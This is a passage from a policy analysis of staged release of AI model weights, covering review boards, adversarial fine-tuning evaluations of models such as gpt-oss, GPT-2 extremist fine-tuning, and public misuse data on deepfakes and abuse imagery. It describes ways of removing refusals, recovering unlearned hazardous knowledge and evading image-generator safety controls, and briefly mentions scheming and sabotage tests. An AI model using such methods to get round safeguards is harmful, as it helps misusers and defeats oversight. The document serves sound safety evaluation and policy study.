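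The table suggests that reporting gets weaker as the number of recipients rises. The main reason is probably the time it takes to read the reports. Four partners sending an update every four weeks produce one a week on average. If Meta had put the same condition on 668 entities, it would have received nearly 170 a week, plus draft papers to review within 30 days. Individual terms also take time to agree, so a developer can negotiate them with a handful of institutions but not with thousands.

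There are only four cases, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model and wanted specific evidence. Meta mostly wanted people to do research, and would have had less use for progress reports even from four recipients. The cases also jump from four recipients, with required reporting, to several hundred, without it. A developer could presumably manage 30 or 40 partners with short quarterly reports. It could also give the weights to hundreds of people but require reports only from those studying misuse. None of the four developers tried either approach, so nobody knows how well they would work.

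### Deciding to widen access

OpenAI is the only developer documented as having used its restricted group's findings in deciding to publish the same weights. Stability AI decided on a public release before its restricted stage began. Its announcement of 10 August 2022, which opened access to researchers, said one would follow soon. The release came twelve days later, on 22 August, which left enough time to find an obvious fault but hardly enough to design, run and write up a study. In that time the company added its safety classifier and the public licence, which allowed commercial use.

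Stable Diffusion version 1.4, which Stability AI recommended to the public, was trained for 470,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights), compared with 440,000 for the researchers' version 1.3. The two are similar enough that most findings about one should apply to the other, although nobody in the restricted group had tested version 1.4. This difference matters much less than the jump from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters at the end of the GPT-2 release.

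In July 2022 Meta had still announced no date or test for widening access to OPT-175B, and said only that it would refine its strategy before it considered extending access beyond research. Its researchers had reasons to wait. In *OPT* they wrote that the technology was premature for commercial deployment, and reported that the model produced toxic text more often than two comparable models. They had chosen not to apply the known methods for reducing this, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. Limiting who could have the largest model partly made up for safety work that Meta had not done. This is a sensible use of a restricted stage, but it also means that waiting would not have made the model ready for the public. Somebody would have had to do the missing work. (The smaller models went straight to the public without the same mitigations, so Meta must have considered them less worrying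 or more useful.)

Meta had not planned a public stage for LLaMA. Instead, it opened access with a new model, Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 free for research and commercial use. By then Meta no longer tied feedback to early access to the weights. It had commissioned outside testers to attack Llama 2 before the release, and on release day it launched a programme that academics could apply to join, to share what they learned and set a research agenda. This roughly resembled OpenAI's relationship with its partners, except that the academics joined after everyone could download the model.

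### Proposals for a neutral board

In all four cases the developer chose who would examine its own model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had identified this as a problem in 2021, using GPT-2 as its example. It argues that developers who choose who gets early access expose themselves to charges of favouritism, selective distribution and manipulating how the public sees the product. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" or auditors from the US federal government decide who goes first.

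The proposal also aims to make the group of testers more varied and auditors more honest about what they find. A board could deliberately choose people from a range of disciplines and parts of society, and so uncover more of the ways people might use a model. Auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and would have less to fear if an independent body decided who got access.

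Letting a board choose the recipients would not remove this fear completely. OpenAI could end a partnership with 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and Meta could end a licence at any time. Unless those terms also changed, recipients would be protected when they applied but not after they published. They would have some protection that hosted users lack, because the developer cannot switch off their copy of the weights. But they would be breaking the licence if they kept using that copy after the licence ended, and they might want access to the developer's next model.

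Two of the 2021 report's editors, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, and two colleagues developed the idea in May 2022, two weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a foundation models review board that would work as follows:

1. A developer posts a call for proposals, describing the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
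2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including the developer, and they can question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer provides the access.

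This board is weaker than the one in the 2021 proposal, because the developer sits on it and can overrule it. Liang and colleagues relied on publicity to limit overruling, since the wider community would know when a developer had gone against the board's advice. They thought that a board dominated by developers would not deserve public trust, but that one without developers might get little done. The compromise is probably necessary while participation is voluntary, because a company that risked being forced to hand over its weights would have little reason to join.

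The design improves on Meta's form. Reviewers would judge the scientific merit and importance of the research, and could give priority to work on safety and bias, whereas Meta's criteria were mostly about the applicant. Researchers would request the kind of access they needed, so someone who only had to query the model would not receive the weights. Results from smaller models would strengthen a proposal, which makes staging by size useful within staging by audience. For instance, a researcher could run an experiment on the public 30-billion-parameter OPT model, then apply for the largest one to see whether the result held.

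Liang and colleagues also wanted to set conditions for widening access. They proposed releasing a model first to colleagues the developer trusts, then to people who apply through a public call, and finally to everyone. The public release would happen only after there had been time to analyze the model and it had met a safety standard. Stability AI's and Meta's announcements include no such conditions. However, the proposal doesn't specify the standard or the length of time, which are the hard parts to decide.

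The main practical difficulty would be the number of reviews. Three reviews for each of the 4,500 OPT-175B requests would have meant 13,500 reviews in twelve weeks, and LLaMA's requests would have needed 300,000. Requiring a proposal would deter many casual applicants, so the real numbers would be lower, but a volunteer board still could not serve everyone who wanted LLaMA. The board would suit a smaller first group, and the developer could then use a simpler check for the next few thousand people. For large-scale reporting, Liang and colleagues suggested a process closer to software maintenance, in which users report failures publicly and the developer tells them about updates.

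Developers were still making these choices themselves in 2024. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined the access programmes of companies that keep their weights private. It found that developers controlled access and could favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less, and that their selection processes might lack the resources or transparency to earn trust.

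## What vetted researchers can find out about misuse

Skilled researchers with a model's full weights can find out the worst it can do, whether its safety training survives modification, and which defences still work afterwards. They do not learn how often the public would try to misuse it.

### Why fine-tuning reveals more than prompting

Evaluators usually test a model by writing prompts and looking for harmful answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that this gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Someone with the weights is also not limited to prompts.

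Che and colleagues measured the difference on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone cause harm. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of modification to the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the original model and the models from three of the methods answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

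| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A team limited to prompting would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but a modification to the model recovered nearly all of it. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood attacks best, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attacks, so it gives a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract from a hosted model.

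Hosted access rarely allows this kind of work. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some closed services offer fine-tuning or a view of the model's internals, but generally in a very limited form. Most of the studies CSET examined that involved either one needed the weights.

Outside testers are especially useful for checking defences. Casper and colleagues note that developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that lasts thousands of steps, so it is unclear whether any current method is a serious barrier.

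### Extremist text from GPT-2

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's four partners, did an early study of this kind on GPT-2 in 2019. They wanted to know whether an extremist group could fine-tune the model on its own writings to produce propaganda with little effort. They thought such groups would care less about fake news than about flooding comment threads, where a post only has to be roughly on topic and fit the group's ideology.

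The team collected four sets of texts:

- **White supremacism:** manifestos by five men who carried out or attempted mass shootings.
- **Jihadist Islamism:** English translations of several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State.
- **Anarchism:** material including 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy* and the book *Anarchy 101*.
- **Marxism-Leninism:** works by Lenin, Mao and Muammar Gaddafi, and a 1988 treatise from Peru's Shining Path.

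The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set and generated about 50 passages from each copy. Every passage began with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". To see whether the model stayed on topic, they then used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the four pieces.

There is no accepted way to score ideology, so the team used two proxies. It listed the ten most distinctive terms in each copy's output, which matched the ideology of the training texts, whereas the original GPT-2 wrote about a wide mix of subjects. It also used software to sort the passages into four topics, which largely separated along ideological lines. A second sorting method worked less well, producing one obviously Marxist word list, with "proletariat" and "bourgeoisie", and one obviously Islamist list, but none that was clearly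 right-wing extremist.

Both proxies measure vocabulary and subject matter more than argument, and this limitation shows in the study's examples. The anarchist copy produced a passage about income inequality statistics that could have come from a newspaper column. A white supremacist passage attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos lists arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them. The study is good evidence that GPT-2 could pick up an extremist movement's language from a small amount of text. It is much weaker evidence that the output would recruit anyone, because the team had not yet tested it on readers, though it planned to survey extremism experts and ordinary people. The study also did not compare the sizes of GPT-2, so OpenAI could not learn from it how much the largest version would add to what extremists could already do with the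 smaller ones.

The team also tested the detector built into the fake-news model GROVER on text from the fine-tuned copies, without training it on any examples of that text. It was far less accurate than on text from the original GPT-2, though the sample was small. OpenAI found a smaller drop when it used the original GPT-2 to detect machine-written text. Solaiman and colleagues report that this method was 83% to 85% accurate on ordinary GPT-2 text, but 76% accurate on text from a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

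Newhouse and colleagues argued that the weakened detector was still useful because it labelled almost all human writing correctly, so it would be reasonable to suspect a network if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged. That holds if the detector wrongly flags one human post in a thousand, but if it wrongly flags one in fifty, about 2% of posts in an entirely human network would be flagged too.

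### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Unlike GPT-2, today's chat models have safety training, so a simple prompt test may mostly measure how often they refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The company fine-tuned the model for harm and compared the result with models that people could already use.

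The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for better answers. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by training it on specialised data and giving it practice with a web browser, and in computer hacking.

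The biology results below compare the fine-tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that was available only as a hosted service, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | What the model must do | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
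|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how behind biological threats | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

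The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version did better than the human expert baseline. Testing only the released version would not have measured the model's knowledge. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

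Fine-tuning improved the model much less at hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which more hacking practice did not fix.

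The experiment also tested limits on training data as a defence. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities, but o4-mini did no better on biology once OpenAI had trained it to stop refusing. The cut therefore seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues cite more successful studies, in which filtering out a whole scientific domain greatly reduced what a model knew, even after a lot of later fine-tuning. They suggest that the results depend on how the developer does the filtering. Even a model that lacks the knowledge can often answer if given a textbook containing the answer.

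OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which would probably have improved too, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses have the opposite effect, because the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker might restore the filtered biology material. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either domain. Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

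### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models. Of the 37 model families they looked at, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

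Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the company's 32-billion-parameter coding model with three other open-weight models on hacking and biology. Meta did not fine-tune the model for harm because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is doubtful for weights that anyone can download, because one expert can modify a model and post the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of publicly shared text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Meta called fine-tuning a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it in future evaluations.

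Thinking Machines did include such a test for Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that it released on 15 July 2026. Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages through text, images and audio. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, measured against the company's rules for the model |
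| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognises that someone is testing it |

Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous abilities. The variants gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The outside testers also found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what those models already allow. Where relevant, they found no meaningfully weaker safeguards either. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

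From Thinking Machines' description, this attack appears narrower than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply reveals the abilities its refusals hid. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker would do next. The Inkling variants are therefore good evidence of what someone could do by removing the refusals, but weaker evidence of what they could do by then spending a million dollars on specialised training.

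Thinking Machines also published fewer results. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for how well the released model resists harmful requests, including 78% on the adversarial part of the FORTRESS benchmark, the highest of the six open-weight models it compares. But the company says that refusals are not a lasting safeguard once people have the weights. Dangerous abilities matter more in this case, and for those the card gives conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot check how close Inkling came to the other models.

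The company repeated the tests for a smaller model, Inkling-Small, which it released two weeks later. This was sensible because findings about a large model do not automatically apply to a smaller one trained differently. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, compared with Inkling's 77.6%.

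### Commissioned tests and open-ended research

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each ran a short test with a few chosen partners and set most of the questions themselves. Neither gave the weights to a large group of researchers for months before publishing them.

A commissioned test has some advantages that an open-ended stage would find hard to match. The developer can make sure that somebody examines the worst harms, which hundreds of researchers following their own interests might all overlook. The developer can also run the same questions on several models, which is necessary for estimating marginal risk, and can use private test questions that would be dangerous to publish and training methods that few universities could afford. The results arrive before the release decision, and fewer people hold copies of the weights that could leak.

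But commissioned tests mostly find harms that someone thought to list. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology and hacking, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. Researchers with months to work can follow up on something unexpected and try other kinds of attack. Casper and colleagues list several ways of modifying a model besides fine-tuning, and say that tamper-resistance research has mostly ignored them. Thinking Machines says that people understand how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights directly.

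A team can test in a week whether an existing detector fails on a fine-tuned model, but building a better one and letting others attack it takes much longer. Researchers who choose their own questions and can publish without permission can contradict the developer. Thinking Machines' four testers, by contrast, gave their results to the company, which summarised them in a few sentences.

A developer could combine the two forms by commissioning tests of the most serious harms first, then giving the weights to a wider group of researchers with no fixed list of questions. This would take a few more months and increase the chance of a leak.

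### When a search finds nothing

If researchers show that a model can do something harmful, every identical copy of its weights can do it too, even if later tests fail to reproduce the result. The finding proves only what they demonstrated. For example, Middlebury's researchers showed that GPT-2 could imitate the language of extremists after fine-tuning, but not that it could persuade people. If an ability appears only after expensive training, only people who can pay for that training have access to it until one of them publishes the trained copy.

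The harder testers look for an ability without finding it, the stronger the evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in every hundred attempts. Ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, and 367 attempts would all fail about 2.5% of the time. Meta gave each model ten attempts at each hacking challenge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

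The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. In the experiment on unlearning, more prompting of the same kinds would probably not have revealed what fine-tuning recovered. A negative result is therefore much more useful if the report includes the methods, the budget and the number of attempts. OpenAI's paper gives much of this information, including the attempts that failed. OpenAI tried three further ways of improving the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points. This makes the negative result for hacking fairly strong for the tools available in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the same weights today, because people who downloaded gpt-oss can now use it with better software and training data than OpenAI had during the tests.

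## What vetted use cannot show about the public

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss estimated what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do with the weights. The harm that follows a public release also depends on how many people get the model, how many of them want to misuse it and how many know how to. A restricted stage reveals little about these numbers, because the developer chose everyone who takes part.

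### Five factors behind public misuse

A rough estimate of the harm to expect from the public is the product of five factors:

expected harm = number of users × share with harmful intent × share of those able to act × success rate × harm per success

The success rate is the share of able misusers who achieve what they set out to do. Because the factors multiply, a developer who guesses one of them ten times too low gets a total ten times too low, even if the other four are right.

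| Factor | What a restricted stage can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | How many researchers apply | How many other people will want the model |
| Share with harmful intent | Almost nothing | Everyone whom the application form rejects or puts off |
| Share able to act | How much skill, time and money a misuse takes | How many people have these, or will get help from someone who does |
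| Success rate | How often skilled people succeed, and against which defences | How often other people succeed, and what better tools will change |
| Harm per success | How convincing the output is | What happens to victims, and what changes once the output is common |

Researchers can best measure the success rate of a misuse, because they can attempt it many times under controlled conditions. They will usually succeed more often than an ordinary person would, so their results tend to overestimate the public's success rate, at least until better tools become available.

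The share of people able to act is harder to estimate because misusers help each other, for instance by posting models whose safeguards they have removed. The factors also affect one another, since people who would never have gone to any trouble over a misuse may try it if it becomes easy. The formula is therefore more useful as a checklist of things to find out than as a forecast.

### What no misuse among 668 holders would prove

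Meta's restricted stage for OPT-175B shows how little a developer can learn about intent from approved users. Suppose Meta could see what all 668 approved entities did with the model, and none misused it. If each had the same probability p of misusing it, the chance of seeing no misuse would be (1 − p)^668. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.45%, so Meta could be 95% confident that p was no higher than about 0.45%.

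Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. When nobody in a group of n people does something, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by n, and 3 divided by 668 is 0.45%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.)

A limit of 0.45% would still allow for up to 4,500 misusers among a million downloaders. If the true rate were 0.1%, the 668 holders would show no misuse 51% of the time, yet a million downloaders would include 1,000 misusers. The table below gives the same calculation for groups about the size of those in other releases. The rule of three doesn't work for very small groups, so the first row uses the full formula.

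| Holders, none of whom misuse the model | Comparable group | Highest likely rate | Misusers among a million downloaders at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPT-2's partner institutions | 53% | 530,000 |
| 668 | Entities approved for OPT-175B | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | Researchers with Stable Diffusion | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | Requests for LLaMA | 0.003% | 30 |

If no one misuses the weights during a restricted stage, that rules out more than a few dozen misusers per million only if about 100,000 people had the weights, roughly as many as applied for LLaMA. Giving the weights to that many people would not restrict access very much.

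These limits are also too optimistic, because they treat the holders as a random sample of the public. If 0.5% of the public would misuse a model and the application process keeps out nine in ten of them, about 0.05% of approved holders would be misusers. A group of 668 holders would then have a 72% chance of showing no misuse, while a million downloaders from the public would include about 5,000 misusers. Better screening makes the restricted stage safer, but it also makes the record from that stage less informative about the public. Approval also changes how people behave, since named holders have more to lose than anonymous downloaders.

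Misuse also appears in the record only if the developer finds out about it. If only one case in ten came to light, a clean record among 668 holders would be compatible with a misuse rate of up to 4.5%, or 45,000 people in a million. Meta required no reports from OPT-175B's recipients, so it could easily have missed cases.

Evidence of misuse would be much more informative than a lack of such evidence. If even one of 668 screened and named holders had used OPT-175B to run a scam, Meta would have had good reason to expect a higher rate of misuse among people it had not screened.

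### What researchers wanted to do with OPT-175B

Researchers could still teach a developer about misuse if they set out to study it, but few seem to have planned this for OPT-175B. In July 2022 Meta gave eleven examples of what applicants wanted to do:

- answer scientific questions;
- classify clinical data and make predictions from it;
- prove lemmas and theorems in mathematical logic;
- find ideas for practical quantum physics research;
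- generate quantum "games", a kind of interactive proof;
- design proteins;
- develop new compression algorithms;
- translate languages for which little data exists;
- interpret other kinds of data through language;
- analyse bias in survey interviews;
- moderate online platforms.

None of these is a test of misuse. Moderation comes closest, since moderating requires recognising abusive text, but the researcher would be using the model to catch abuse, not produce it. A protein designer might notice that the model could help with something dangerous, but would probably learn nothing about its use for spam or harassment.

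The list is limited evidence because it describes requests, not finished projects, and Meta chose the examples for a public announcement, where a plan to generate propaganda would have been out of place. Some of the 668 may well have studied misuse. Even so, Meta wanted researchers to help define the risks and limitations of such models, and the examples show that volunteers apply to continue the work they already do. OpenAI learned how GPT-2 handled extremist writing because it had a partner whose job was to study extremists.

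### A version of the same model in front of the public

On 5 August 2022, ten days after publishing that list, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. The largest version was OPT-175B, trained further for conversation. Meta again gave that version's weights only to approved researchers, but members of the public could talk to the bot on a website. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that the harms of language models are often so unexpected that conversations with real people are perhaps the best test of safety.

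The public turned out to include many hostile users. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed about 30% of participants as adversarial, meaning that they tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages. Paid crowdworkers then read a sample of the messages:

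| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The bot was about four times as likely to write something inappropriate when the user was hostile, so a test with only polite users would have made it look safer than it was.

The 30% figure is loose. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if software flagged more than 5% of its messages, a split they called relatively arbitrary. Conversations averaged about 23 messages, so two flagged messages could be enough. Insulting a chatbot is also very different from using one to defraud somebody. The figure is good evidence that the public behaves differently from invited testers, but weak evidence of what share of people have seriously harmful intent.

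Meta could also compare the public with people it had paid. BlenderBot 3 had a filter that checked each message and changed the subject if it detected something unsafe. Meta had trained the filter on Wikipedia comments and on conversations written by crowdworkers, some of them deliberately adversarial. Xu and colleagues scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it caught unsafe messages without raising false alarms. It scored between 80 and 94 on the four older datasets, but 51 on conversations with the public. After the researchers retrained it with labelled examples from the public, it scored 98 on those conversations. Its scores on three of the older datasets hardly changed, and its score on the fourth fell from 86 to 79.

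The drop to 51 overstates the difference between the two groups. The filter was already running on the website, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. A new filter of the same quality would probably have scored higher. But the improvement from retraining is hard to explain unless the public's conversations contained patterns missing from the crowdworkers' conversations. Vetted researchers are probably less typical of the public than crowdworkers are, so a filter built from the researchers' conversations might do no better.

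BlenderBot 3 also gives a rough idea of how much voluntary reporting misses. Users marked 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while the crowdworkers judged 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times as many. Researchers may report more conscientiously than chatbot users, who have little reason to do so, but given this gap, the earlier assumption that one case in ten is reported seems reasonable.

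### After the public release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers knew about the main danger before they gave researchers the weights. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper that introduced the underlying method, warns about "deep fakes" and notes that they disproportionately affect women. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card for one of the versions that researchers received, lists impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. The research licence barred recipients from distributing the kinds of content on the card's list. That licence survives in a copy of *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the public licence that followed it. During the restricted stage, ETCentric reported that the planned release was controversial, partly because the model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public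 figures.

The card's entry on sexual content covered images made "without consent of the people who might see it", which protects viewers more than the people in the pictures. The safety classifier that Stability AI added for the public release also served viewers, who could adjust its settings. It helps someone who gets a sexual image by accident, but does little to stop someone who wants one of a classmate or an actress.

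*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) measured part of what followed Stable Diffusion's public release. It studied Civitai, a website where people share modified versions of image generators. The first version that its uploader labelled as depicting a celebrity appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched and about three months after the release. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such versions, with almost 15 million downloads in total. People were still adding nearly 2,400 a month in December 2024. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

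The researchers then looked more closely at about 2,080 versions, on Civitai and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that imitate real people. All derive from Stable Diffusion or Flux, an image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Of these versions, 96% target women, as do 95% (773 of 810) of those derived from Stable Diffusion.

Only 2,804 users had uploaded a celebrity version to Civitai. About half of them had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975. A restricted stage with 1,000 researchers might include nobody like that user, and leaving out one such person would greatly change the estimated harm. The share of people able to act is also very hard to forecast, because someone who downloads a finished version, as happened 15 million times, doesn't need the skill to make one.

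These numbers are counts of models and downloads, not harmful images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity versions had the tag "sexy", but Civitai's rules against portraying real people suggestively give uploaders a reason to omit it. The researchers could not see privately shared versions. The numbers also don't isolate the marginal risk of Stable Diffusion, because people were already faking intimate images with ordinary editing software and might have used another generator without it.

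The evidence on child abuse imagery is more serious but harder to connect to one model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and works to remove such imagery online, began monitoring AI in early 2023. Its analysts saw the first AI-generated examples that spring, more than half a year after Stable Diffusion's release. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that they identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded age and gender.

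The trend is less smooth than that comparison suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts that year's increase in the combined total at 14%. These figures imply that the number of images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. They also depend on what analysts find, which may be a small part of what exists.

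The totals cover every AI tool, so they do not show how much of the imagery came from Stable Diffusion. But Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by an American organisation that rates technology for families, states that people have used the model to create and sell lifelike abuse images, in some cases thousands by one person. Stability AI tried to prevent some of the worst content with an update in July 2023, but people could remove the new protections or keep using older versions. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models, which they can run offline without moderation.

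Even without a restricted stage, the developers foresaw deepfakes and whom they would mostly hurt. The misuse list on the model card does not single out child abuse imagery. A longer restricted stage could have tested how easily someone could adapt the model to produce a convincing likeness of a real person, which is part of the success rate. It could not have shown that thousands of people would do this, that a few would do it hundreds of times, or that the numbers would still be growing two years later. The actual stage lasted twelve days, which left no time for such a test, although a leak also gave some outsiders the weights during that period.

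A better forecast might not have changed the decision, since Stability AI had already promised a public release. But a company would find it harder to treat deepfakes as a regrettable side effect if it had an estimate of 15 million downloads than if it knew only that deepfakes were possible.

### Experts who imitate misusers

Supporters of restricted stages can reply that a developer does not need real misusers, because experts can play their part, as they do in tests of worst-case ability. For some harms, these tests supply most of what a developer needs. If a million people download a model, a single person with the intent and skill to make a biological weapon could be enough to cause a disaster. Whether one in a hundred thousand users or one in ten thousand has harmful intent therefore matters much less than whether the model gives such a person real help, which experts can test.

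A modified image generator will produce a deepfake almost every time it is asked, so measuring the success rate more precisely adds little. The total harm depends mainly on how many people want to make deepfakes and how often they do it. Experts can show that a deepfake is possible, but not how popular deepfakes will be. Most of the harm from spam, harassment and small frauds also comes from volume.

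Imitation also depends on guessing what misusers want, and developers have guessed wrong. OpenAI began giving outside developers hosted access to GPT-3 in June 2020, starting with a small private group. Since GPT-2 it had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion, and had worked with outside experts to develop demonstrations of them. It designed its first rules and monitoring around risks such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of people attempting a much wider range of misuse. This included kinds it had not anticipated or had expected to be less common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

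OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. The company came to believe that short posts, which draw attention to misleading material, might be the greater danger. Middlebury's researchers had come closer to identifying this danger in 2019, when they expected extremists to flood comment threads. Experts with different backgrounds can therefore correct each other, but a developer cannot tell in advance whose guess is right.

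OpenAI learned all this from a hosted service. A developer that had published its weights would not have seen the medical spam unless somebody traced it back to the model.

Experts working alone or in small teams also cannot reproduce what crowds do. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes users of image generators who formed online communities, traded tips on Reddit for getting better results and avoiding safety controls, and saved their work in case a site banned them. Such cooperation raises both the share of people able to act and their success rate. Members of these communities can learn from the failures of hundreds of strangers, far more people than a vetted researcher can ask for help.

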